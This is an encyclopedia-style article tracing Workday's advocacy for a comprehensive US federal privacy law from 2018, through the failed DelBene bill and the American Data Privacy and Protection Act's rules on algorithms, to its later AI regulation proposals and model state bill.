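# Workday's advocacy for a comprehensive US federal privacy law

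## Workday's first case for a national privacy law, 2018 to 2021

Workday is an American company that sells human-resources and finance software to large organisations. Since 2018 it has asked the federal government for a comprehensive privacy law, one statute covering personal data across the whole economy in place of separate laws for areas such as health records, bank records and children's data. Members of Congress introduced such bills in 2021, 2022 and 2024, but none passed. Workday still listed "privacy and international data flows" among its priorities in its *Public Policy Advocacy Report* (2026). When it began to propose rules for artificial intelligence, it took some of its ideas from privacy law.

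Workday started in 2005. Companies, schools and governments use its applications to recruit, train, manage and promote their staff, and to run their accounts. Workday (2021) reported that more than 45 percent of the Fortune 500 were customers by August 2021. On its current policy page, *Driving public policy that fuels trusted innovation*, the company reports that its software processes nearly one in three US job openings. Customer subscriptions brought in $1.03 billion of the $1.18 billion in revenue that Workday (2021) announced for the three months to April 2021.

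In its privacy statement, Workday (2024) stresses that it neither sells the data its customers store nor uses that data to sell advertising. It also distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions (US bills usually call the processor a service provider). When an employer keeps its personnel files or receives job applications in Workday, the employer is the controller and Workday is the processor. An applicant who wants to know what the system holds about them must therefore ask the employer, since Workday "cannot respond directly". Workday is the controller of a smaller body of data, including its website visitors' details and its logs of how people use its products. It uses those logs partly for its own research.

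A German case suggests that a company using Workday's software is responsible for the staff data it chooses to load. The company was testing the software, and its works council had agreed that it could load a few kinds of data, such as names and work locations. The company also transferred salaries, private addresses, birth dates and tax numbers. As the law firm Fisher Phillips recounts in *Workday Ruling*, an employee then claimed damages under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The claim concerned the company's decision to transfer the data, and the employee did not need to show that Workday had mishandled it.

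### US privacy law in 2018

The United States had no equivalent of the GDPR. It had federal laws for financial institutions, health providers, schools and children's data, and every state had a law on notifying people of data breaches. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, also had a general power to act against unfair and deceptive business practices. Workday listed these protections in its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2018), and considered them stronger as a whole than their reputation abroad.

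In June 2018, California passed the California Consumer Privacy Act, a broad law that took effect in 2020. Other states began to draft their own laws, and Fisher Phillips observes in *Federal Privacy Legislation on Horizon* that they often used California's as the model. Companies that had been content without a federal law now faced the prospect of many state laws.

Two disputes have held up a federal statute. One is over preemption, the rule by which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. If Congress preempts state privacy laws, companies follow one set of rules in every state, but Californians lose any protections their own law gave them beyond the federal standard. If Congress sets only a minimum, states can go further, and businesses still face the differing state rules they complain about.

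The other dispute is over the private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company for breaking the law without waiting for a regulator to act. Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, includes this right, but the comparable laws of Texas and Washington do not, according to JD Supra's *The U.S. Approach to Privacy*. Supporters argue that regulators have too few staff to pursue most violations. Businesses answer that class actions can make even a technical violation ruinous. The consultancy Protiviti (2019) called preemption and the choice of enforcer the "watershed questions" in Congress. In *HR Policy Urges Congress to Consider Differences* (2022), the HR Policy Association, a trade group for the human-resources chiefs of large employers, still described preemption and private lawsuits as the major sticking points.

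### The comment of November 2018

By autumn 2018, debate in Congress had picked up. *Consensus and Controversy*, a paper from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy officers, describes a Senate hearing in late September where most witnesses came from industry, which annoyed privacy advocates. At about the same time, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comment on a list of outcomes that federal action on privacy should produce, but did not ask whether Congress should legislate.

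Workday answered that question anyway in its comment of 9 November, writing that the outcomes "can only be achieved via a comprehensive Federal data privacy law". The contact for the comment was Chandler Morse, a former aide to Senator Jeff Flake. According to his biography in Workday's *Federal Forum*, he set up the company's Washington office late that year.

Workday wanted Congress to build the law on the privacy principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies. The principles are voluntary and date from 1980. Their attraction for Workday was that dozens of governments had already accepted them, and that they had American roots, so that Congress could adopt them without seeming to import European law. The company went through NTIA's outcomes with the eight principles as a checklist:

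| OECD principle | What it asks of an organisation | Workday's finding on NTIA's outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Collection limitation | Collect data fairly and within limits | Present |
| Data quality | Keep data relevant, accurate, complete and current | Missing |
| Purpose specification | State the purpose when collecting the data | Too weak |
| Use limitation | Do not use the data for incompatible purposes | Too weak |
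| Security safeguards | Protect the data against loss and misuse | Present |
| Openness | Be open about practices and policies | Present |
| Individual participation | Let people see and challenge their data | Present |
| Accountability | Answer for following the other principles | Present |

Workday objected that NTIA had addressed data quality only through minimisation, which is a separate idea. An employer could hold very little data about an applicant and still have the dates of their last job wrong. On new uses, NTIA wanted organisations to explain how they use data and to keep use and sharing reasonable. Workday pointed out that neither demand restricts "new unanticipated purposes". Suppose an employer collects home addresses for payroll and later feeds them into a model that predicts who will resign. The employer could announce the change and use no more data than the model needs,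 but it would still be using the addresses for a purpose nobody had in mind when they provided them.

These two requests are the most substantive part of the comment, because in both Workday asked for more protection than the government had proposed. They would probably have placed little burden on Workday itself, since its customers decide what data to collect and why, so most of the burden would fall on those customers. As a supplier, Workday already worked under similar limits, such as the requirement in California's new act that a supplier's contract forbid any use of the data beyond the contracted service.

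Workday backed the FTC as the law's enforcer and supported giving it more resources and statutory authority, including the power to write rules. The FTC had mostly enforced its general prohibition one company at a time, which left other firms to infer from each case what the law required. Workday said rules would provide clarity "without waiting for caselaw to develop". The company did not say what penalties the FTC should be able to impose.

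Workday also argued that a comprehensive law would give consumers confidence that their data stays protected even when companies use it for machine learning, and that this confidence would encourage innovation. It offered no evidence for this. The mechanism is plausible where people can choose whether to hand over their data, but it fits Workday's own market less well, since a job applicant can hardly refuse to fill in the employer's form. The employers who buy the software are the people whose confidence matters most to Workday's sales. Workday nevertheless continued to link privacy to artificial intelligence in its advocacy. In June 2019, in its *Response to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Request for Information* (2019) on AI standards, it called data the "lifeblood" of AI and urged the agency to build privacy into any plan.

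### Data flows and the EU

Much of the comment concerns cross-border data transfers. EU law lets personal data flow freely from the EU only to countries whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. Transfers to other countries need a further legal instrument. Workday's *Response to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Request for Information* (January 2019), on a planned privacy framework, lists several that the company had in place. Workday had certified to Privacy Shield, a transfer scheme between the EU and the US, on the day it opened in 2016. It offered customers the Commission's standard contract clauses. It had won approval for binding corporate rules, a company-wide code that the Irish regulator reviewed and the British and Dutch regulators checked. Workday expected that a US law based on the OECD principles would lead the Commission to judge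 US protection adequate, making many of these instruments unnecessary.

Workday did not hide its commercial interest in the free flow of data. A customer has to bring its data together in one data centre region before the software can analyse its whole workforce, and Workday told NTIA that its services could not reach their full potential without free flow of data. This interest predates Workday's call for a privacy law. The firm APCO Worldwide lobbied for Workday in 2015 and 2016 for about $60,000. In federal lobbying filings published by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, APCO listed an "open and free-flowing approach to data transfer and data protection rules" among its aims, but not a comprehensive privacy law.

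Workday's argument was flawed in treating adequacy as a matter of consumer privacy law. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, chiefly because American intelligence agencies had broad access to Europeans' data and Europeans had no effective remedy. A statute governing private companies and based on OECD principles would not have fixed that, and Workday's comment contains nothing on government access. The replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, took effect in 2023 without any federal privacy statute. Workday had welcomed it in October 2022 in *What the New EU-US Data Privacy Framework Means for Cross-Border Data Transfers*, basing its confidence on new safeguards against government access and new rights of redress.

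So Workday got much of what it wanted from adequacy without a statute, and the data-flow case for one looks weaker now than it did in 2018. Some of that case still holds, because the framework covers only companies that certify to it and Workday itself expected a challenge in the European courts.

### Suppliers and their customers

Workday's last request in the comment was for federal action to recognise differences between business models. Workday contrasted firms that make money from personal data with firms like itself that sell subscriptions to other businesses. It did not tell NTIA how federal action should treat them differently.

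Workday was more specific a year later, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, was drafting a privacy framework to help organisations manage risk. Workday devoted nearly all of its *Response to NIST's Request for Comment on the Preliminary Draft Privacy Framework* (2019) to arguing that NIST should distinguish controllers from processors. It had already made this argument jointly with Okta, a company that sells login software. NIST wanted to avoid terms specific to any one legal system. Workday replied that the GDPR and an international privacy standard both make the controller-processor distinction, and that California's act draws much the same line between a "business" and a "service provider". It proposed changes to the introduction, the glossary and several other parts of the draft. It warned that without these changes,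 organisations would try to cover every duty in the framework and get little practical value from it.

This was a fair reading of the law at the time, and there is a good reason to distinguish between supplier and customer. If a supplier had to answer requests from its customers' employees, it would have to look into files it otherwise has no legitimate reason to open. But the distinction also leaves the customer with most of the duties owed to individuals, which is convenient for the supplier. It is easiest to defend where the software only stores and retrieves what the customer enters. Where the software ranks or recommends applicants, the supplier's design choices affect the result, so "on the customer's instructions" is a less complete description of what happens.

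Workday's June 2019 response on AI raises a similar difficulty. Workday asked NIST to separate AI uses that "directly affect consumers" from those in "the enterprise context". Hiring software fits both categories, since a business uses it and it can affect whether someone gets a job.

### Preemption and private lawsuits

In its 2018 comment, Workday took no position on either of the disputes that divided Congress. It complained that federal law was divided by sector and asked for "a harmonized legal environment in the U.S." That phrase could be read as a call for preemption, but Workday did not ask Congress to override any state law or mention California's act, then less than five months old. It complained only later, in a post on global data transfers, of contract clauses that vary "even between states in the U.S."

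Workday also took no position in the comment on a private right of action. The FTC is the only enforcer it names, and its preference for rules over case law suggests little enthusiasm for litigation, though that is an inference from tone. NTIA had not asked about legislation, which may explain the omission. When Workday told NIST in January 2019 that it had "publicly called for" comprehensive federal legislation, it repeated the OECD and adequacy arguments and again did not address either dispute.

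In May 2019 Ashley Goldsmith, Workday's chief people officer and co-chair of a committee at the HR Policy Association, spoke about companies' privacy practices on a call for the association's members. She said the question about new uses of data was "should you do it?", according to *Association Data Privacy Call Explores Challenges in Practice and Policy* (2019). The association later urged Congress to treat employees' data differently from consumers' data, whereas Workday had asked in 2018 for a law that "protects all individuals".

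### Representative DelBene's bill

In March 2021, shortly after Virginia passed its own privacy law, Suzan DelBene, a Democrat from Washington state, introduced the Information Transparency and Personal Data Control Act, H.R. 1816. The bill would have let people see and correct their data and required companies to get consent before sharing sensitive data, such as financial, biometric and location data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Democrat Renews Data Privacy Effort With First Bill of 2021* (2021). It directed the FTC to write detailed rules covering controllers, processors and third parties, according to BillTrack50's summary. DelBene wanted "one set of rules for businesses to operate in". General Counsel News' *Information Transparency and Personal Data Control Act Introduced in Congress* notes how much the text borrowed from the GDPR.

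Several of these features match Workday's earlier requests: FTC rulemaking, a separate category for processors, and compatibility with foreign law. The bill's rules centred on sensitive information, so in that respect they were narrower than the OECD principles, which apply to personal data in general.

Workday lobbied on H.R. 1816. Its own lobbyists named the bill in filings that ProPublica collects in *Lobbying by WORKDAY, INC*, and the outside firms it hired named it in filings on a second ProPublica page, *Lobbying by Workday, Inc*. Neither set of filings shows whether Workday supported the bill, opposed it or sought amendments. The form has a field for "specific lobbying issues", but lobbyists don't have to state a position. The entry in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2024) for Workday, a typical later example, is a list of topics followed by a bill number. Lobbyists can volunteer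 more, as APCO did in 2015 when it wrote that it would "promote" free-flowing data.

Workday appears to have published no endorsement of H.R. 1816, though other business groups did endorse it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), for example, wrote to DelBene in support on the day she unveiled the bill. Workday may well have been sympathetic, since it had already asked for much of what the bill contained, but the filings cannot establish that. Thirty Democrats and no Republicans sponsored the bill, according to LegiScan's *Information Transparency & Personal Data Control Act* (2021), and it never left the subcommittee that received it on 12 March 2021. By the time it lapsed in January 2023, attention had moved to the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which had sponsors from both parties.

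## The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 and its rules on algorithms

Frank Pallone and Cathy McMorris Rodgers introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152, on 21 June 2022 with one other Democrat and one other Republican. Pallone, a Democrat, chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles privacy, and McMorris Rodgers was its ranking Republican. Roger Wicker, the ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, promoted the bill in the Senate.

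The bill would have let companies collect, use or pass on personal data only as reasonably necessary to provide something the person had asked for, or to serve one of 17 listed purposes. This limit would have applied whether or not the person had consented, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's report on the bill, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022). The bill would also have let people see, correct, delete and export their data, and opt out of targeted advertising. The FTC would have enforced the law through a new privacy bureau, alongside state attorneys general and state privacy agencies.

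Earlier bills had mostly followed one party's position on preemption and private lawsuits. *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, compares several of them. A bill from Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, let individuals sue and overrode only state laws that gave people less protection. A November 2021 draft from House Republicans overrode state laws and did not allow private lawsuits. H.R. 8152 combined the preemption Republicans favored with the private lawsuits Democrats favored, but limited both.

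The bill would have preempted the comprehensive privacy laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia. It would have left many other state laws in place, including those on civil rights, data breaches, facial recognition and employees' privacy. It also specifically exempted Illinois's biometric law and Californians' right to sue over data breaches.

The text that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved would have let individuals sue over violations of certain sections only, starting two years after the act took effect, or about two and a half years after enactment. They could have won compensation, a court order and legal fees, but no fixed sum per violation. They would have had to notify the FTC and their state's attorney general first, and a company facing a claim for a court order would have had 45 days to fix the problem.

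### The ban on discriminatory uses of data

The committee-approved text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022). Its section 207, on civil rights and algorithms, begins by barring covered entities (the bill's term for controllers) and their service providers from collecting, processing or transferring covered data in a way that discriminates in the provision of goods or services because of sex, race, color, disability, religion or national origin. A shop that used browsing data to hide discounts from Black customers would have broken this rule. Individuals could have sued over violations, and the FTC would have had to share what it learned about them with any federal agency that had power to act.

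The bill made exceptions for companies testing their own systems for unlawful discrimination, for efforts to diversify a pool of applicants or customers, and for private clubs. It did not include age as a protected characteristic. The Congressional Research Service counted sexual orientation as one, although the text lists sex but not sexual orientation. The committee's report cites the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, which treated firing someone for being gay as sex discrimination.

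The ban probably did not cover hiring, because a job is not a good or a service in the ordinary sense, and the bill's definition of covered data, discussed below, excluded most information about applicants.

### Impact assessments and design evaluations

The rest of section 207 dealt mainly with covered algorithms. The bill defined these as processes that use machine learning or similarly complex techniques to make a decision, or help a human make one, "with respect to covered data". It put one duty on large organisations that used such algorithms and another on the organisations that built them.

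| | Impact assessment | Design evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A large data holder using a covered algorithm in a way that poses "a consequential risk of harm" | Any covered entity or service provider that knowingly develops a covered algorithm to process covered data for "a consequential decision" |
| When | Within two years of enactment, then every year | Before deployment, with the duty starting within two years of enactment |
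| Content | The design process, purpose, data (including training data) and outputs; whether the algorithm is necessary and proportionate; steps to reduce harm | A review of the design, structure and inputs, including training data, to reduce the same harms |
| Recipients | The FTC within 30 days; Congress on request | The same, and a service provider's customer on request |

A large data holder was a company with annual revenue of at least $250 million that handled the covered data of more than five million people and the sensitive data of more than 200,000. Both covered entities and service providers could qualify. The design evaluation had no size threshold, so a start-up selling a credit-scoring model would have had to conduct one.

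The bill required the assessment to address a list of harms, including harms to minors and harms in access to housing, education, employment, health care, insurance and credit. The company also had to cover disparate impact by race, sex, the other protected characteristics or registered political party. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral produces worse results for one group.

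These duties would have made companies record information that many had never written down, such as what data trained a model. The committee noted that some companies already did this voluntarily, while many large ones continued to deploy algorithms that might pose serious risks. But section 207 set no minimum standard for algorithms to meet. It did not require a company to withdraw an algorithm that did badly in an assessment, or to have an outsider check the assessment (whether companies should assess themselves became contested in the debate over AI rules). Publishing a summary was optional, and companies could leave trade secrets out of it. The FTC could use what it received only to enforce the act and existing consent orders.

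A rejected job applicant or borrower would have gained little directly from the assessments. They would have had no right to see one and could not have sued a company for failing to make one, because the bill allowed private suits over discrimination but not over the algorithm duties. The main beneficiary would have been the FTC, which would have had to study the documents and report to Congress within three years on best practices and ways to reduce harm.

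The bill defines 40 terms but leaves two of the most important, "consequential decision" and "consequential risk of harm", undefined. It gave the FTC two years to publish guidance, but the first assessments were due by the same deadline, so companies might have had to begin their assessments without it.

### A retailer ranks job applicants

Suppose a large retailer uses a supplier's software to rank people who apply for jobs in its shops. The software scores each application form with machine learning, and a recruiter reads the list from the top.

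The retailer is a covered entity because it decides how to use its customers' data. If it has a big loyalty scheme and stores card numbers, it is probably a large data holder too. The software uses machine learning and helps a human decide, and ranking is one of the examples in the definition of a covered algorithm. The remaining question is whether the software works on covered data.

The bill's rules on algorithms probably do not apply to the example. Covered data means information linked to a person, but the bill excluded "employee data", which it defined to include data about job applicants. Information about an applicant is employee data if a prospective employer collected it during the application or hiring process and uses it "solely for purposes related to" the person's status as an applicant. The application forms in the example meet both conditions. Without covered data there is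 no covered algorithm, so the retailer would not have to conduct an impact assessment and the supplier would not have to conduct a design evaluation. The supplier would also not count as a service provider under the bill for this work, because that definition depends on covered data too.

Two arguments that the bill covered hiring are weak. The first is that listing "determining access to" employment among the harms to assess would be pointless if the bill did not cover hiring. But that list governs the contents of an assessment, and a company owes an assessment only for an algorithm that processes covered data. The second is that the duties apply "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That clause settles conflicts with other laws and does not change what a defined term means.

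The employment item also matters outside hiring. If the retailer uses people's browsing data to choose who sees a job advertisement, that data is not applicant data, because nobody has applied yet. Targeted advertising was one of the 17 permitted purposes, so an algorithm that showed warehouse jobs mostly to men could have needed an assessment. The committee's summary supports this reading, since it describes these harms as "related to advertising for housing, education, employment" and the other listed areas.

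The answer for the ranking tool changes with the data it uses:

| Data | Covered data? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Application forms, used only for hiring | No | No duties under section 207 |
| Applicants' shopping histories | Yes, because the retailer collected them as a shop | An impact assessment, though the limit on purposes would probably forbid this use altogether |
| Applications that a recruitment agency collects on its own account | Probably, because the agency is not the prospective employer | Possible duties for the agency and its supplier |
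| Application forms that the supplier also uses to improve its product | Unclear | A possible design evaluation by the supplier |

The last case matters most to a software company. The exclusion applies only if the employer collects, processes and transfers the data solely for purposes related to the person's application. Training a model that will rank applicants for other employers is hard to describe as such a purpose. If the exclusion does not apply, the forms are covered data. A supplier that sets its own purposes for covered data is also a covered entity under the bill, so it would be responsible for the training. It is unclear whether the finished tool would count as a covered algorithm, because the supplier would have built it from covered data but customers would run it on employee data.

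If the bill had not excluded applicants' data, the supplier would have had to evaluate the design before release, and the retailer would have had to assess its own use every year. The retailer would have struggled to describe the training data without help, so the bill required the supplier to hand over its evaluation on request. A supplier that ran the ranking on its own servers might also have been "using" the algorithm, in which case a large supplier would also have had to carry out annual assessments.

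### The employers' case for the exclusion

The HR Policy Association (2022) had asked for the exclusion before the bill appeared. In a letter to Congress of 6 May, it wrote that employers need personal data to pay wages, administer benefits and withhold taxes, and that laws on disability, family leave and background checks already protect much of it. It argued that consumer rights such as deletion and opting out would "do more harm than good" at work.

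This argument is convincing for payroll, where letting employees delete their tax records would cause problems, but much less convincing for algorithms. An impact assessment does not give anyone a right to delete data, and the laws named in the letter do not require employers to examine how a ranking tool works. Congress could have exempted workplace data from the consumer rights and still kept it within section 207.

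After the committee vote, the association welcomed the exclusion. Chasen, its vice-president for workplace policy, wrote in *House Panel Passes Data Privacy Bill with Strong Bipartisan Support* that it had "long advocated" for such exclusions. He also told members that they would have to submit annual assessments of algorithms that screen job applicants, but the bill's text does not support this for ordinary screening. Chasen quoted the part of the exclusion about employees acting "in a professional capacity" but not the part about applicants, which may explain the difference. His reading shows that a specialist could think the bill regulated hiring software.

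Chasen also pointed out that the bill left state laws on employees' privacy in place. Workplace data would have been exempt from the federal rules but still subject to the states' rules. This soon mattered in California, where a temporary exemption for employees' and applicants' data expired on 1 January 2023.

### Workday's position

Workday lobbied on the bill, H.R. 8152, through both its own lobbyists and outside lobbyists it hired, according to two ProPublica lists of bills named in lobbying filings. The only other comprehensive privacy bill on either list is Representative DelBene's H.R. 1816. The lists do not show which quarterly reports named H.R. 8152, but the earliest possible one covers April to June 2022, since Pallone introduced the bill in late June.

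As with H.R. 1816, the lists don't include Workday's position on the bill, though the company may have endorsed it elsewhere. Workday cited the bill in 2023 when arguing for rules on AI.

Workday had earlier asked for a single national law, an FTC with power to write rules, real limits on new uses of data, and a clear line between controllers and processors. The bill largely met all four requests. It required a service provider to follow its customer's instructions and help the customer answer individuals' requests. The provider was not liable for a customer's violation merely because it had received the data lawfully.

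In other respects the bill would have done little for Workday's business. The company had wanted "a harmonized legal environment", but most of the data in its human-resources software is employee data, which the bill left to the states. Workday had also hoped that a federal law would persuade the European Commission to judge American data protection adequate. But the bill defined an individual as a person "residing in the United States", so it would have given people living in Europe no rights over their data when a company transferred it to the United States.

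Workday's own duties under section 207 are uncertain. Its revenue was well above $250 million, but a large data holder also needed data on five million people, and the employee records of Workday's customers would not have counted. It could therefore have held records on much of the American workforce without being a large data holder. The bill would probably have placed few requirements on its hiring tools as long as they used applicants' data only for the employer that had collected it. So Workday had reason to be comfortable with the algorithm rules, but that does not show what it thought of the private right of action, on which it had taken no position in 2018.

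### The vote and the stall

On 20 July 2022, the committee approved the bill 53 to 2, which Chasen called the strongest show of support in Congress so far for a comprehensive privacy measure. The two opponents, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Diaz Barragán, were both California Democrats. Earlier in the session, the committee had rejected an amendment from Eshoo 48 to 8.

California had the most to lose from preemption. Its attorney general and nine others wrote to Congress that the bill would set a "ceiling" on privacy rights where a federal law should set a "floor". They wanted states to stay free to respond as technology changed. This objection is especially serious for a law on algorithms, because Congress had taken years to produce one bill and might not revise it soon. The bill's exceptions partly addressed this concern, since they would have let states keep using their civil-rights and employment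 laws against a discriminatory hiring tool.

The committee defended preemption mainly on grounds of cost. Its report cites an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that separate privacy laws in every state could cost businesses over $1 trillion in ten years. Other members argued that the bill's protections were strong and that the country needed one standard.

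Senator Cantwell objected instead that the bill had "major enforcement holes", according to the Congressional Research Service. She may have meant provisions such as the delay before individuals could sue and the freedom to hold most adults to arbitration agreements. She also wanted a broader "duty of loyalty". Her own bill would have prohibited any use of data that causes or is likely to cause injury to the person concerned, while the duty in H.R. 8152 prohibited specific practices. A general duty can cover harms that nobody foresaw, but it leaves companies less sure of what they may do.

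Pallone, Rodgers and Wicker said in a joint statement that the bill struck "a meaningful balance" on the key issues. On 25 August, 48 public-interest groups urged House Speaker Nancy Pelosi to move it forward, warning that failure could delay progress for years. But Chasen reported that many business groups had concerns about both preemption and enforcement.

Cantwell's opposition mattered because any Senate version would normally have gone through her committee. The National Law Review reported that she might take up her own privacy bill there instead. On 1 September, Pelosi, a Californian, said she would not hold a vote on the current version, though she promised to work with Pallone on it. The IAPP's *Reviewing the House committee changes* describes House members still refining the text afterwards, but the full House never voted. The House committee filed its report on 30 December, four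 days before the Congress ended and the bill lapsed.

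## From privacy law to AI rules, 2022 to early 2024

While the American Data Privacy and Protection Act awaited a House vote, which never took place, the FTC began to consider its own privacy rules. In August 2022 it issued an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which agencies use to gather views before they draft a rule. The notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), invited comments on whether the agency should regulate how companies collect, analyse, keep and sell consumer data. It counted workers as consumers, as the HR Policy Association (2022) pointed out in its response. The FTC also asked how common algorithmic errors are, and whether companies give automated decisions more weight than they deserve. An FTC rule could therefore have covered hiring software, most of which the House bill left out.

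The HR Policy Association objected that Congress had not clearly authorised the FTC to regulate this area. It cited the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make rules of great economic or political significance.

Chandler Morse, who ran public policy at Workday, also wanted the FTC to look to Congress for AI rules, judging by the title of an article he published on LinkedIn. He probably meant the House bill, since *Towards Trusted Innovation* (2023), Workday's short paper on US AI policy, links to the article, apparently where it cites that bill. That position would fit Workday's 2018 comment, which supported giving the FTC statutory power to write rules, but it doesn't show that Workday shared the association's view of the FTC's existing powers. Waiting for Congress would also have suited makers of hiring software, since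 the House bill would have required little of them, though that isn't evidence of Morse's motive.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has since taken a similar position. In April 2026 he asked senators for a federal privacy law that the FTC could enforce, but said the agency should not become a general AI regulator, according to Hughes (2026), in *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*.

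### Three ideas from privacy law

Workday published its paper in June 2023, five months after the House bill lapsed. The company asked for AI regulation and took three of the paper's main recommendations from privacy law.

Workday wanted rules to cover only consequential decisions, those affecting a person's access to an "essential opportunity" such as a job, credit, health care or housing. It cited the American Data Privacy and Protection Act as a leading proposal because the bill focused on tools that pose a "consequential risk" to individuals. The bill did not define that term, so Workday's examples were an improvement. They also went further than the bill on Workday's own business, since Workday listed hiring, promotion and firing first.

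Workday preferred to hold companies to account through impact assessments. The GDPR and several state privacy laws already required them, so many companies knew how to conduct them. Workday also liked that the assessments "do not rely on still-nascent technical standards".

This is a good reason to think companies could start quickly, but it is little evidence that assessments work. Workday called them "proven" without giving evidence that they had reduced harm. Experience with privacy assessments also only partly prepares a company to assess AI. A privacy team knows how to record what data a system uses, why it uses it and who can see it. But a hiring tool can pass those checks and still rank older applicants lower. Detecting that requires a statistical comparison that a privacy team may never have made.

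Workday also reported a "growing consensus" among lawmakers, business leaders and civil society in favour of impact assessments. It linked to sources including a report from BSA, a trade association for software companies, and a paper that the consultancy Access Partnership produced with Workday. Access Partnership's *AI Governance* advertises a webinar that the two firms held on the subject, with speakers from BSA, the Commerce Department and the California legislature. The interest was real, but Workday had helped to create some of it. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI law, the first broad one passed by a state, with one based on notice and disclosure, and dropped the annual impact assessments, according to Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers.

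The third idea was to give developers and deployers separate duties, as privacy law does for controllers and processors. Workday had pressed NIST in 2019 to distinguish between controllers and processors. Under the AI proposal, each party would be responsible for what it controls. The developer knows how it built the tool but may not see the customer's data or control the settings, while the deployer controls how it uses the tool but not the design.

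The analogy is loose, because a developer chooses the training data and the scoring method before any customer gives instructions. Workday partly allowed for this by accepting that developers should assess their own tools, which is more responsibility than a processor normally has. But it kept the processor's main defence. *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level* (Laufer, 2024), a set of slides for state legislators, lists among the features of developers that they "don't make consequential decisions".

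### Workday's requests to Congress in 2023

Workday first testified to Congress on 31 October 2023, when Josh Lannin, one of its technology executives, appeared before the Senate's subcommittee on employment and workplace safety. In *Written Testimony of Josh Lannin*, Lannin (2023) wrote that Workday "strongly supports new regulations on AI" for consequential decisions such as hiring, promotion and termination. His discussion of AI governance covers Workday's internal reviews, NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk and a set of industry best practices, but does not call for a privacy statute. His recommendation to the subcommittee was for better federal data on the labour market.

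The omission doesn't mean that Workday had lost interest in a privacy law, since an employment subcommittee would not have written one. But Workday was now asking for AI regulation in its own right, whereas in 2018 it had offered machine learning as one more reason to pass a privacy law.

Several weeks later, Morse interviewed Lannin for the Workday podcast *Reshaping Work with AI, Skills, and Responsible Innovation*. Morse said "we're still staring at Congress", hoping for a comprehensive privacy bill. "Workday supports it," he added, "but we've been waiting a while." This endorsement is clearer than anything in the lobbying reports, but Morse didn't name a bill or say whether the law should preempt state laws or let individuals sue.

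Morse expected AI law to follow the same path as privacy law. After Europe passed the GDPR, people had turned to Congress for an American equivalent, and the states had acted when Congress did not. Europe was now about to finish its AI Act, Congress was "very much in learning mode", and he predicted a "tsunami" of state activity.

He was largely right. State legislators introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, according to Workday's *Working to Ensure Public Policy Builds Trust and Drives Innovation Forever Forward*, a post on its plans for 2025. (In the post, Workday also promises to continue its "years-long advocacy for a strong federal privacy law", separately from its plans for AI.) Congress had passed no law on AI in the workplace by late 2025, according to *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace* (2025). But the comparison leaves out that federal law already prohibited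 discrimination in hiring, whether or not an employer used software, so AI hiring tools were never as unregulated as much consumer data had been.

### The model state bill

On AI, Workday drafted a model bill and took it to state legislators without waiting for Congress. The Record, Recorded Future's news service, obtained a copy marked confidential and described it in March 2024 in *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. The Record found language close to the draft's central elements in six bills introduced that January and February in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington.

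Workday told The Record that it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island. In Connecticut, State Senator James Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the draft. In Washington, State Representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies. In California, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan quoted Morse in the press release for her bill as saying that Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

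It is harder to tell how much of the shared language started with Workday. One of the disputed phrases limits the rules to tools that are the "controlling factor" in a decision. Bauer-Kahan's earlier bill, AB 331, included the same limit in 2023, and Workday praised the bill for this in its June paper. Workday may have influenced AB 331 too, but state legislators also copy from each other.

The campaign followed a method that had worked for privacy. Maroney had led a multi-state group of legislators who shared drafts, and several states had copied Connecticut's privacy law. He used the same group for AI, and on 1 March 2024 a Workday executive presented the company's ideas to the group. Morse told Maryland lawmakers that states needed a common model so that regulation "doesn't collapse under its own weight". Shavers made a similar case for consistent rules. Years later, on another Workday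 podcast, Morse described drafting legislation as a tool "we use pretty regularly".

Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told The Record that neither Workday's model bill nor the bills resembling it gave workers the right to sue if AI harmed them. Workday answered that California's bill would put the state attorney general and the Civil Rights Department in charge of oversight. Critics replied that such offices have too few staff, and often too little expertise, to police AI in every workplace. Workday had avoided the issue of private lawsuits in its 2018 comment on privacy, so the model bill is better evidence of its position on them, at least for AI.

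### Who should check the tools

The critics also objected that the model bill relied on impact assessments and did not require outside audits. In June 2023, Workday had called third-party audits "promising in the medium- and long-term" but thought it too early for a law to require them, because there were no agreed technical standards or common criteria for auditing an AI tool and no binding professional rules for auditors. Two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool, and a company could hire the more lenient one. Workday warned that a premature requirement might reduce trust in AI.

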